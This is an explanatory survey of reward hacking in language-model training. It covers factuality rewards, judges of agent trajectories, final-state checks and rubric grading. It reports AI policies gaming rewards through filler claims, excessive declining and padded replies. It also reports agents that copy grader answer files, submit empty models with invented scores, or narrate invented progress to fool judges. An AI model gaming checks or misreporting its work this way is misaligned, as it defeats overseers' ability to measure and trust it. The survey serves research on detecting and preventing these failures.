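Some of the answers look like this. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model answered that it had no information about him and described what garden designers do, such as considering the climate and the soil. This answer scored 0.93 on the first term. Asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple and scored 0.84. The judge used for the relevance term did not rate either answer above the reference model's, but that could lower each answer's score by at most 0.1.

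Amatya and colleagues found that, among the biographies, the reward rose with the number of filler claims. They call this reward hacking. It does show a weakness in the reward, but there is little evidence that the policy learned to exploit it during training. Filler appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, the bottom of the 36% to 46% range for the methods that write long answers. The reward also hardly changed during their training run of 400 steps, about a tenth of the original run's length.

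### Rewards for format, refusal and brevity

The other methods show more directly how a factuality score can improve without better answers. KnowRL gives a policy 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. If the policy is right with probability *p*, attempting an answer earns 3*p* − 1 points on average, so declining scores higher on average whenever *p* is below two-thirds. When Amatya and colleagues used the learning rate in the released code, or skipped the supervised training that comes first, the policy declined at least 96% of the questions. With the full procedure and the paper's settings, it declined 0.2%.

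The published KnowRL model nevertheless declined 93.0% of 500 SimpleQA questions, up from 10.2%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. Its reported accuracy still rose from 2.00% to 5.71% because that figure excludes the questions it declined. This rise matches the improvement in the original paper.

FAITH, a method trained on short questions, cut the average biography from 274 words to three. The short answers the policy was trained to imitate are a more likely cause than the reward, because the biographies were already down to three words after the supervised stage, before the policy had received any reward. Amatya and colleagues say that the reward favors short answers, since it can accept an answer that contains only part of the reference.

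Format can also decide how methods rank. When the team scored every method's answers with every method's reward, FactGRPO's answers scored highest on FactGRPO's reward only because all the other methods' answers failed its format check.

### Five methods on equal terms

The five original papers used different models, data and measures, so their results can't be compared directly. Amatya and colleagues therefore trained Llama 3.1 8B with each method and scored the results with VeriScore, a successor to FActScore that checks claims against web search results. They also had a model label each claim as relevant or irrelevant. The table shows the results for biographies.

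| Method | Claims per answer | Share supported | Share supported and relevant | F1 with relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No factuality training | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.036 |

F1 combines the share of claims that are supported with a measure of coverage that reaches its maximum at 20 supported claims. FAITH has the highest precision but by far the lowest F1, because its answers contain very few claims.

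FactGRPO's 0.017 in the last column was the only real improvement that was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the team raised the 20 to 23. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, FactGRPO lost about 18 points of accuracy and FAITH about 25. The other three stayed within two points of the untrained model.

This doesn't rule out the methods, because the team trained each one only once, on a small model and with less computing power than the original papers used. Some gains held up under the original conditions. The published FactAlign model made 19% fewer unsupported claims than the model it was based on, and 6% more supported ones.

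The choice of source also affected the scores more than the choice of method. When the team checked the biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points for the methods that write long answers, and the ranking changed. A true claim that the source doesn't mention counts as unsupported, so asking whether the source supports a claim is different from asking whether it is true.

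### Rewarding relevance and coverage

An obvious response to filler is to give the relevance term more influence than it had in the FactGRPO runs. There it added about 0.03 to an average reward of about 0.3, and leaving it out made no measurable difference.

Amatya and colleagues suggest, as future work, a stricter reward that counts only claims that are both supported and relevant. The claims about Tudor ships would then earn nothing. But such a reward would also penalise much useful detail. On claims where two human annotators agreed, the model that labelled relevance was correct for 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. The reward could also still count repeated claims, since they are about the right person. VeriScore counted "was a community leader" and "was an community leader" as two supported claims. Adding the filter from *CORE* should prevent this, but a policy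 could still write a few safe, relevant sentences and leave out everything difficult.

To discourage omissions, *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares the answer with a checklist of facts. Its main reward is

κ × recall + γ × precision + μ × truthfulness, with κ + γ + μ = 1.

Recall rewards the policy for including verified facts that the base model already knew, precision rewards accuracy on matters the checklist covers, and the third term discourages false claims about anything else. Three vague sentences about Mary I would score poorly on recall. However, a policy can do well by covering what is on the checklist, and including an important fact that is missing from it adds nothing to recall. Because the checklist comes from what the base model knew, its gaps are likely to be in the subjects the model knows least about.

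### No reward for a text with an error

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) use a judge that checks the whole answer for contradictions with retrieved documents, rather than counting claims. The reward is 1 if the judge finds no contradictions and 0 if it finds any.

Filler no longer helps under this rule, because an answer without errors already gets the maximum reward and every further claim adds a risk of losing it. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of containing an error that the judge detects, an answer with ten claims gets the reward 60% of the time, and one with thirty claims only 21% of the time.

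The team trained Qwen3-8B with this reward and, for comparison, with VeriScore as the reward.

| Measure | Before training | VeriScore reward | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Wrong answers to short questions | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| AlpacaEval score, for general helpfulness | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |

Both rewards made the model more accurate, but the VeriScore reward made it less helpful. Chen and colleagues report that this reward led the model to make true but vague or irrelevant statements. This is better evidence than the FactGRPO rerun that policies exploit claim counting, because helpfulness dropped during training and did not drop with the other reward.

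An all-or-nothing reward does not by itself keep answers helpful. Chen and colleagues kept the claim-by-claim score but gave a reward of 1 to any answer scoring above 0.5, and helpfulness still fell. They also had the judge rate the factuality of the whole answer from 0 to 10, and the policy exploited the judge's bias toward certain styles.

With the all-or-nothing reward, the average biography fell from 30.0 claims to 13.6, mostly because the model wrote fewer wrong ones. The number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The model didn't know more than before, since its accuracy on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, was 20.6% when it had to answer, compared with 20.2% before training. When allowed to decline, it did so 55.2% of the time.

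A model can now score well by saying very little. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns the full reward, as would an empty answer. The reward doesn't prevent this, so the training procedure has to. Chen and colleagues added a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any test of general ability. In one experiment with a weak penalty, the policy wrote very short, uninformative answers, which tripling the penalty prevented.

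The judge is also now asked whether the documents contradict a claim, rather than whether they support it. An invented detail passes if no document mentions the matter, so a policy could learn to make up details too obscure to check. That doesn't seem to have happened in these runs. The share of wrong claims fell in the final tests, which counted a claim as correct only if documents supported it. However, these results come only from the team that designed the reward, since Amatya and colleagues left it out of their comparison.

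## Judging tool calls and completed tasks

A judge of factual text needs documents to compare it with. When an agent reports on its own work, the evidence is in its tool calls and the system it worked on, so a developer has to decide how much of that evidence to show the judge. In the refund example, the developer has three main options.

| What the judge sees | A question it can answer | What it can't establish |
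|---|---|---|
| The request and the final reply | Does the reply resolve the request? | Whether the agent paid the refund |
| The trajectory, which is the full record of the agent's reasoning, tool calls and results | Did the agent follow the procedure? | Whether anything changed that the tool results don't mention |
| The state of the system afterwards | Did the customer get the right amount? | Whether the agent checked eligibility first, or what it told the customer |

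### Planting faults in correct runs

*trajectory-judge* compares these views in its simulated customer-service desk. A fixed script handles each refund request correctly. It verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility, pays or escalates, and replies. A program then plants one fault in a copy of the run and replays the tool calls, so the correct verdict is known without human labels.

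The test set has 100 clean runs and 50 with each of six types of fault. Two judges based on Qwen2.5-14B assessed the runs. One saw only the request and the final reply. The other also saw every step and was prompted to check each one against the written procedure. The table shows how often each judge flagged a run as faulty.

| Type of run | Is the final refund or escalation wrong? | Flagged from the reply | Flagged from the steps |
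|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | No | 33% | 0% |
| Wrong tool: looks up the order again instead of the policy | No | 34% | 100% |
| Invented argument: requests the policy for a made-up product | No | 34% | 100% |
| Skipped precondition: pays without checking eligibility | In half the runs | 74% | 100% |
| Ignored observation: pays an unauthorised amount | Yes | 76% | 100% |
| Stopped early: neither pays nor escalates | Yes | 100% | 96% |
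| Unsupported claim: adds an invented promise to the reply | No | 50% | 18% |

The reply-only judge seems to catch about three-quarters of the unauthorised payments. But in the first four types of fault, the reply is identical to the one in the clean run, so the judge has no way of detecting them. It flagged the clean originals just as often. The study measures this with *paired discrimination*:

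Δ = (share of faulty runs flagged) − (share of their clean originals flagged).

For the reply-only judge, Δ is zero on all four types. Its flag rates differ between types because it flagged some situations more often than others, even when the runs were clean. It flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds but none of the 50 clean escalations for expired, non-refundable or wrongly claimed orders. The program could plant unauthorised payments only in runs that ended in a refund, so the flag rate for those faults was also high.

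A second model, Llama 3.1 8B, shows why recall on planted faults needs this correction. Given the steps, it caught 99% of the faults, but it flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one.

The reply-only judge had a 33% false-alarm rate even though its prompt told it not to treat being unable to see the steps as evidence of a failure, and to flag a run only if the reply itself gave a reason. If 5% of an agent's runs were faulty, only 9% of the runs this judge flagged would be faulty. The false-alarm rate was also unstable. It fell to 23% on the same 100 clean runs with the same prompt and a newer version of the software that runs the model.

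### What the steps add

The judge that checked the steps flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs. With so few clean runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of runs were faulty, about 40% of its flags would be wrong.

The judge was much worse at checking the reply. It missed 41 of the 50 invented promises, and whether it caught one depended on the wording. The program used four invented sentences. The judge flagged the one about an apology voucher all eight times, but flagged the other three only once in 42 runs. In one run, the agent said it had cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the record. The judge approved all six steps and accepted the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. In 11 of the 41 misses, the judge mentioned the invented promise in its reasoning and accepted it.

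A developer could separately ask the judge whether a tool result supports each statement in the reply. The study did not test this, but it would be the claim-by-claim method used for biographies, with the trajectory as the source.

The two judges differed in their instructions as well as in what they saw, so a further experiment tested these differences separately. When the model saw every step but had to judge only whether the reply was right, it still caught all 100 refunds that the agent had paid without a check or in the wrong amount. But it caught only 32 of the 50 invented arguments and 6 of the 50 wrong tools. When the model had to check each step but couldn't see any, Δ on these faults stayed at about zero. The judge therefore needed to see the steps. The instruction mattered for the invented arguments and wrong tools, which were mistakes in reading the policy and didn't affect the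 payment.

Planted faults may also be easier to spot than real ones. In the study, Qwen2.5-14B also handled 60 requests itself, and a rule check found 13 faulty runs, all of which had stopped early. The judge that checked the steps flagged only 6 of them, although it had flagged 44 of 50 planted early stops in the same session. In the 7 it missed, the agent looked up the order and then wrote a reply that read like a resolution, whereas the planted version left an obvious holding message. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13, but also 18 of the 47 runs that passed the rule check.

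### Changing only the agent's narration

The system produces the tool results in a trajectory, but the agent writes the reasoning between them. The agent can describe its work favourably even when the work is poor, just as a programmer can add a comment saying that faulty code is correct.

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) measured how much this narration affects the verdict. The researchers collected 800 trajectories in which agents did tasks on websites, such as booking a hotel. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote the agents' reasoning, while the actions and screenshots stayed the same. Nine judges from 2024 and 2025 then decided whether each task had succeeded. Since the rewriting couldn't turn a failure into a success, any extra acceptances were mistakes.

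Two of the five kinds of rewriting changed only the style, making the agent sound more confident or more reflective. The other three added false or misleading content: invented progress, blame on the website for imaginary problems, or a redefinition of the task that made the agent's actions seem to fit it. Invented progress misled judges the most. In one run the agent clicked on the wrong check-in date, and Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly rejected the run. After the narration was rewritten to include a false statement that the agent had chosen the right date, the same judge accepted the run, even though the click on the wrong date was still in the record.

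The paper's abstract reports that false positive rates rose by "up to 90%", which is a relative increase. In absolute terms, invented progress raised the rate by 20 to 30 percentage points for two of the judges, GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V.

| Judge and kind of rewriting | Failed runs accepted before | Absolute rise | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, invented progress | 29.2% | 27.3 points | 94% |
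| Claude Sonnet 4, blaming the website | 15.6% | 7.8 points | 50% |
| o4-mini, blaming the website | 6.4% | 7.5 points | 117% |

In the table, o4-mini had the largest relative rise, but it still accepted only about 14% of the failed runs after the rewriting, while GPT-4o accepted about 56%. Making an agent sound more confident, without adding false claims, raised false positive rates by 5 to 10 points.

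Poor reading of screenshots explains only part of the effect. When the researchers gave GPT-4o written descriptions of the screenshots instead, invented progress still raised its false positive rate by 17.5 points.

They tried two changes to the prompt. The first was a warning to rely on the actions and screenshots and not to trust the agent's account blindly. It reduced the rise caused by invented progress from 27 to 18 points for GPT-4o and from 7.5 to 3 points for o4-mini, but only from 36 to 32 for Pixtral-12B. The second, an instruction to list the key points of the task and check each one, helped less consistently. Several judges still had rises of 10 points or more with either change.

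Both repairs also made judges reject more of the runs that had succeeded. Deleting the narration removes the false claims, but it cut o4-mini's recall by about 13 points, probably because a list of clicks is hard to interpret without an explanation. The researchers conclude that these measures mostly make a judge stricter rather than better at telling success from failure.

A policy in training writes its own narration, so it could learn to write the kind that judges accept. In a small test without training, the researchers ran two agents based on GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, telling one to report problems plainly and the other to sound confident and play problems down. The two succeeded about equally often, but GPT-4o overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 22.9 percentage points. It is still unknown whether training would produce this style. Gupta and Joshi found audits of the checkers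 used on agents' work, but no studies of how those checkers' errors affect training.

### Giving the judge tools

A judge with access to the system can open the files, query the database and run the code instead of relying on the agent's account.

*WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses such a judge for 114 computer tasks that require both a graphical desktop and a command line. The judge breaks each required output into small conditions and looks for evidence of each in the files, screenshots and logs. It also searches the trajectory for nine kinds of shortcut, such as faked screenshots and hard-coded results, and gives the run no credit if it finds strong evidence of one. GPT-5.5 passed 53.5% of the tasks when graded by outcome alone and 33.3% under the full audit, a difference of about 23 tasks. The audited figure still depends on a model's judgement, though people checked a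 sample of its verdicts.

A judge with access to the evidence may still go against it. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four judges that could use tools (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, and the open models Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B) on agents' runs from five datasets. Each judge examined a run three times, and the majority verdict counted. It then examined the same run three more times with a note in the prompt falsely saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion to the judge's. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct, depending on the judge and dataset.

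One task was to copy 200 customer records into a database. Without the note, Sonnet 4.6 counted the new rows, checked their contents and passed the run with a confidence of 0.99. With the note, it made essentially the same checks and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but it deferred to the expert and failed the run with a confidence of 0.7.

Brown and colleagues call this *over-trust*, meaning that the judge reaches the right conclusion and then reverses it to match the note. Three language models compared the judges' records with and without the note and attributed 75% of Opus 4.7's harmful reversals and 67% of Sonnet 4.6's to over-trust. In the rest, the judge invented evidence or requirements, or stopped investigating too soon. The two open models' errors were spread more evenly across the three categories.

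For the Claude judges, reversals were more common in longer investigations. This doesn't show that investigating longer causes reversals, because difficult runs may both take longer to check and be harder to judge with confidence.

The expert's note gave the judge little reason to defer to it, because it named no particular fault, and in the database case the judge had checked the requirements itself. The judge had no way of knowing that the note was false, and an expert might have noticed something it had missed. But the judge was supposed to determine whether the agent had completed the task, and a verdict copied from the prompt adds nothing to what the developer already knew. For the same reason, using a second judge to check the first gives little protection if the second one sees the first one's verdict.

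On four of the five datasets, notes that claimed failure overturned more correct verdicts than notes that claimed success. If such a judge supplied the reward in training, it would more often withhold credit from good work than give it to bad work. On the fifth dataset, SWE-bench Verified, notes that claimed success overturned more correct verdicts.

Brown and colleagues also added one line to Sonnet 4.6's prompt, saying that any earlier review might be unreliable and that the judge should reach its own conclusion. Harmful reversals fell from 18% to 5% of the verdicts that had been correct. Helpful reversals, in which the note led the judge to correct a mistake, fell from 30% to 12% of the verdicts that had been wrong.

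Suppose the judge gets 800 of 1,000 runs right on its own. A note that always contradicts it would reduce this to 716, and adding the warning would bring it back to 784. By the same arithmetic, adding the warning is better than showing the note without it whenever the judge alone is right more than about 58% of the time. The judge would still do best here with no note at all. Brown and colleagues prefer judges that can weigh earlier reviews properly, because about a third of the helpful reversals came from better investigation. The people who wrote their warning knew what kind of note to expect, so it may work less well against other kinds.

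### Checking the final state with a rule

A program that inspects the final state can't be affected by narration or an expert's opinion. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses this method for simulated customer service. After each conversation between an agent and a customer, it compares the database's final state with the expected one. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls this a rigorous test of whether the agent understood the task and carried out the right actions.

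However, some tasks require the agent to refuse. If a customer wants to change a ticket that can't be changed, the correct final database is the same as the initial one. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returned empty responses and did nothing else. It passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, of which an agent based on GPT-4o had passed only 35%.

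The empty agent's result makes the GPT-4o agent's score hard to interpret. If 38% of the tasks require no change, an agent that scores 35% might have completed none of the others, or more than half. A developer can detect the problem by running an empty agent and reporting results separately for tasks that require a change. The check would also need to cover the reply or the trajectory to tell a proper refusal from silence.

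Zhu and colleagues recommend three precautions for checks on the final state. The check should accept every state a successful agent could produce, it should look for unwanted changes elsewhere in the system, and the required state should be complex enough that a trivial change can't produce it. They reviewed ten popular agent benchmarks and found flaws in how seven of them graded outcomes. On one, SWE-Lancer, an agent could score 100% without completing any task.

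In *trajectory-judge*, 175 of the 300 faults leave the refund or escalation correct, so even a perfect check of the final state would miss them. Rules can also check the steps, but they are hard to write for agents that don't follow a script. The study's eight rules caught every fault of four types but none of the wrong tools or invented promises. A ninth rule, which required the script's exact order of calls, caught all 50 wrong tools. It also flagged 27 of the 47 real-agent runs that the other rules had passed, mostly because the agent had escalated more than once.

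### When the agent can reach the checker

A rule check is less reliable if the agent can read or change the files the check depends on. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on multi-step tasks such as analysing logs and training a small model. As in many public benchmarks, some of the grading files were in the agent's workspace. The prompt didn't mention cheating or monitoring, and every task could be solved honestly.

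In one run, o3 had to extract records from a large log. It found a file of precomputed answers that belonged to the grader and copied them. The output was correct, so a check of the final state would pass it, but o3 hadn't extracted the records itself. In another run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a model. It read the checking program, saw that the program never loaded the model, and submitted an empty model file with invented scores.

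Thaman counted such exploits separately from task success by applying rules to logs of everything the agent read, wrote and ran. Rates on the standard tasks ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. On harder versions, which took more work to complete honestly but had the same shortcuts, the rate rose for all 13 models. The two Claude models reached 1.8% and 1.2%, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero reached 22.3%. The increase for any one model with a rate near zero could be chance, but it is unlikely that all 13 rates rose by chance.

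Reinforcement learning may be part of the cause. DeepSeek-V3 has the same architecture and initial training as DeepSeek-R1-Zero but had much less reinforcement learning, and it exploited only 0.6% of the standard tasks. The two models' later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

Thaman then hardened the environment by restricting which files the agent could open, protecting the grading files, making the format checks stricter, verifying each step and randomising intermediate results. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed (83.2% to 82.8%). The 6.5% is hard to reconcile with the 13 models' standard rates, which average about 4.6%, but the drop is large from either starting point. The detection rules may miss new kinds of exploit, so 0.8% is a lower bound.

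Instructions seem to help less than hardening. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven frontier agents machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts that raised the score without solving the problem. The graders judged 57.1% of runs to be reward hacking, and prompts that stressed valid results lowered that share by only 6.2 percentage points. The agents often submitted solutions they had recognised as invalid.

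## Grading against a list of written criteria

A program can check whether a shop's database shows the expected refund, but not whether medical advice is good. If a judge were asked only "Is this a good reply?", its verdict would depend mostly on its own standards. A *rubric* breaks that question into many narrower ones. Each *criterion* describes one thing the reply should or shouldn't do, and has a weight that sets how much it counts. The judge marks every criterion as met or not met.

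Suppose a parent writes "My baby has a fever. What should I do?" and the rubric has four criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a baby under three months with a fever needs urgent medical care | 5 | Met | Not met |
| Asks for the baby's age and temperature | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Advises offering fluids often | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Recommends aspirin | −5 | Not met | Not met |

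Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn such verdicts into a reward with the formula

R = (Σ w g over positive weights + Σ |w| (1 − g) over negative weights) / Σ |w|,

where *w* is a criterion's weight and *g* is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 if not. Both replies earn 10 of the 15 points, or 0.67, although only reply A tells the parent when a fever is an emergency. In reply B, minor advice makes up for the missing warning.

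An empty reply would earn 0.33 for not recommending aspirin. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for which doctors wrote the rubrics, would give it zero, because it subtracts penalties from the points earned and divides by the positive weights only. The choice between these formulas hardly matters in GRPO, because it shifts and rescales the rewards of all replies to a prompt in the same way.

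### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. They did each training run twice, once with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same replies against the same criteria but did not influence training. On the untrained model's replies, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of the medical criteria and 75.8% of the science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92.1% of the criteria in each domain.

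Every 25 training steps, the team looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited, meaning that it had rejected them at the previous checkpoint and now accepted them. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these new credits, by weight, that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = Σ w N J / Σ w N,

where *N* is 1 for a newly credited criterion and *J* is 1 if all three panel models reject it. If the judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the panel unanimously rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

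| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The rate can rise because real improvements become rarer, even if the number of wrong credits stays the same. But the weak judge's reward kept climbing after the panel's had peaked. In the medical run, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36. The policy's HealthBench score also rose, from 0.214 to 0.293, then fell to 0.277, while the policy with the strong judge reached 0.316 and stayed there. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same increase in exploitation under the weak judge.

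The rates under the strong judge are harder to interpret because the panel also makes mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with verdicts from medical and science experts on a separate set of replies. The panel models scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on a measure that weights passes and fails equally, and the strong training judge scored just over 80. Some of the 15% to 28% may therefore be correct verdicts that the panel wrongly rejected. The weak judge scored 76.3 on medicine and 74.5 on science, about four to six points below the strong judge on these ordinary replies, but the two judges led to very different outcomes in training.

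With the rubric in its prompt, the untrained model could already meet most of the medical criteria. It scored 0.75 with the panel, about twice the best score that the policy reached without the rubric after training with the weak judge. Mahmoud and colleagues used this to find a stopping point that doesn't require a panel. They had the policy write replies with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those replies were under the same policy without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns what the rubric requires. In all four runs, it was narrowest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, whereas the weak judge's reward did not indicate that training should stop.

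### What the judges wrongly credited

The four runs produced 53,447 wrong credits. GPT-5.4 described the reason for each one, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three kinds. One criterion requires a reply to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The table uses invented replies to show how each kind of error could arise with that criterion.

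| The judge's error | Share of wrong credits | A reply that it might wrongly credit |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | "Plasma volume increases more than red cell mass." |
| Treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | "Mild anaemia is normal in pregnancy, because of changes in the blood." |
| Takes a related topic for the precise claim | 29.4% | "The amount of blood in the body increases during pregnancy." |

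The categories overlap. In one reported case, the judge gave credit for a recommendation without the reason that the criterion also required. Mahmoud and colleagues count such cases, 16.6% of the total, as unstated content, but these cases could equally count as partly met requirements. If they did, about half of the wrong credits would have gone to replies that met only part of the criterion.

The grading prompt already instructed the judge to consider every part of a criterion and return true only if all were met, except for lists of examples after words like "such as". Both training judges received this prompt, yet the weak one gave about seven times as many wrong credits, so the difference must come from the models and from the replies that each policy learned to write. The instruction may have prevented some errors, but nobody ran the experiment without it. Repeating it more firmly is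 unlikely to prevent the remaining errors.

Rewording the criteria has also had disappointing results. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) had a model clarify the criteria on which judges disagreed most. The judges then agreed more with each other but no more with people. Changing a rubric's content seems to matter more. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) found that content had more influence on a judge's strictness than the rubric's presentation, how the verdicts were combined or the choice of judge. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which policies scored 35.9 on HealthBench when the rubric's writers had reference answers and 32.0 when they didn't.

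### When the rubric favours worse replies

A judge that applies a rubric perfectly can still reward worse replies if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this with the medical model they had trained using the strong judge. The panel compared the trained model's replies with the original model's on 500 prompts. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't.

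The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained model had become worse.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average reply had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. This looks like the problem with counting claims in biographies, where true but irrelevant sentences raised the score.

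The 78.4% also depends on a prompt, since a judge without a rubric still has to be told what to look for. The panel had to rate conciseness and count false claims, and the prompt said that a long reply with several errors should score below a short, accurate one. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) show in *Eat Your Precision* how much such instructions can matter. One of their trained policies beat the original model on 20.7% of prompts when the judge had the same instructions, and on 88.6% when it had different ones. They did not try the second set of instructions on a policy trained with an ordinary rubric, so the reversal might be weaker there too.

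*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal in medicine with Qwen3-4B and two other judges. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model on 65.7% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it on 93.6%. On creative and other writing tasks, both judges almost always preferred the trained model. In science they disagreed, with DeepSeek preferring the untrained model on 1.2% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna on 90.3%. There is therefore strong evidence of harm for medical advice, at least as judged by models, but it doesn't show that rubrics are harmful in general.

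Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is an imbalance in the criteria. *Presence-based* criteria reward a reply for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. *Absence-based* criteria require it to avoid something, such as a false statement. When a model sorted 12,956 criteria, presence-based ones carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based ones 8.6%. Rubric writers can easily list facts that belong in a reply, but they can't list every way it might mislead. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the absence-based share fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to any reply, rose from 25.6% to 60.4%.

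The paper acknowledges that this evidence is correlational, because no run changed only the balance of the criteria. When replies to a prompt met more presence-based criteria, they tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20), but all three could simply increase as training goes on. The proportion of claims that were false had almost no correlation with the number of these criteria met (−0.01). Longer replies therefore seem to contain more errors because they make more claims, not because each claim is more likely to be false.

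### Planted biases

In these runs, the judge's errors and the rubric's gaps are hard to separate. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted one known bias at a time, much as other teams had done with arithmetic. In their environment, CHERRL, one judge scores a reply against the rubric, and a second adds 0.5 to the reward if the reply has a certain feature. They trained Qwen3-4B on each of two datasets with each of four such features, for eight runs in total. The table shows the training step at which the policy began to exploit each feature.

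| Rewarded feature | Instruction following (VerInstruct) | Medical advice (HealthBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | Never | 68 |
| Praise for its own answer | 478 | 460 |
| A particular layout | 301 | Never |

Wang and colleagues suspect that the two unexploited features were too rare in their datasets for the policy to discover, and that it might have found them with longer training. For the other six, the timing of exploitation depended on whether the feature appeared in good replies. The policy took longest to exploit self-praise, whose odds of appearing during the first 60 steps were only about half as high in good replies as in bad ones. The words and blessings were about equally common in both, and the policy exploited them early. Six runs are few for a general rule, but the order makes sense because ordinary learning makes a feature of good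 replies more common, and the bonus can then reinforce it.

The bonus also lowered the policy's HealthBench score. The policy that learned to praise itself scored 36.1, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias.

Wang and colleagues then built an agent to audit the training logs. It saw the prompts, replies, rubrics and total scores, but not the bonus or the name of the feature. It compared early and late replies, guessed what had changed, tested the guess by computation and narrowed down when the change began. The better of its two versions found the trick in all six runs, and its estimate of the starting step was off by 20 steps on average. Claude Code, a general coding agent, also flagged all six, but its average error was between 33 and 70 steps, depending on the model. Two monitors that looked at each step on its own missed three of the runs. All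 six runs contained a trick, so the test couldn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Each trick was a single feature that the team had chosen, and a policy fooling a real judge might combine several.

### Splitting compound criteria

Judges often accept a reply that meets only part of a compound requirement, so an obvious fix is to split the requirement. A guideline in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) gives the example of a criterion that requires a reply to name George Washington as the first American president and to mention his two terms. This should become two criteria, so that the judge can no longer overlook the second half.

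Splitting a criterion also changes how replies are rewarded. Suppose a criterion has three parts and is worth 6 points, and a reply meets one part. The reply should get 0 points if the criterion requires all three parts, and 6 if it requires at least one. Splitting the criterion into three worth 2 points each gives the reply 2 points in either case.

*Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) measured this on HealthBench Professional, whose criteria come from doctors. Dixit and Hosseini split the compound criteria and had the same judge regrade the same replies. Scores fell by 8.2 to 15.9 points in the conversations with an "at least one" criterion and rose by 18.9 points in those with an "all" criterion. The order of the six models they compared didn't change, so the effect matters little for a ranking. It could matter more in training, where partial credit gives the policy a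 new target to optimize. Dixit and Hosseini also point out that a doctor who wrote "all of the following" may have intended to give no credit to a reply that met only some of the items.

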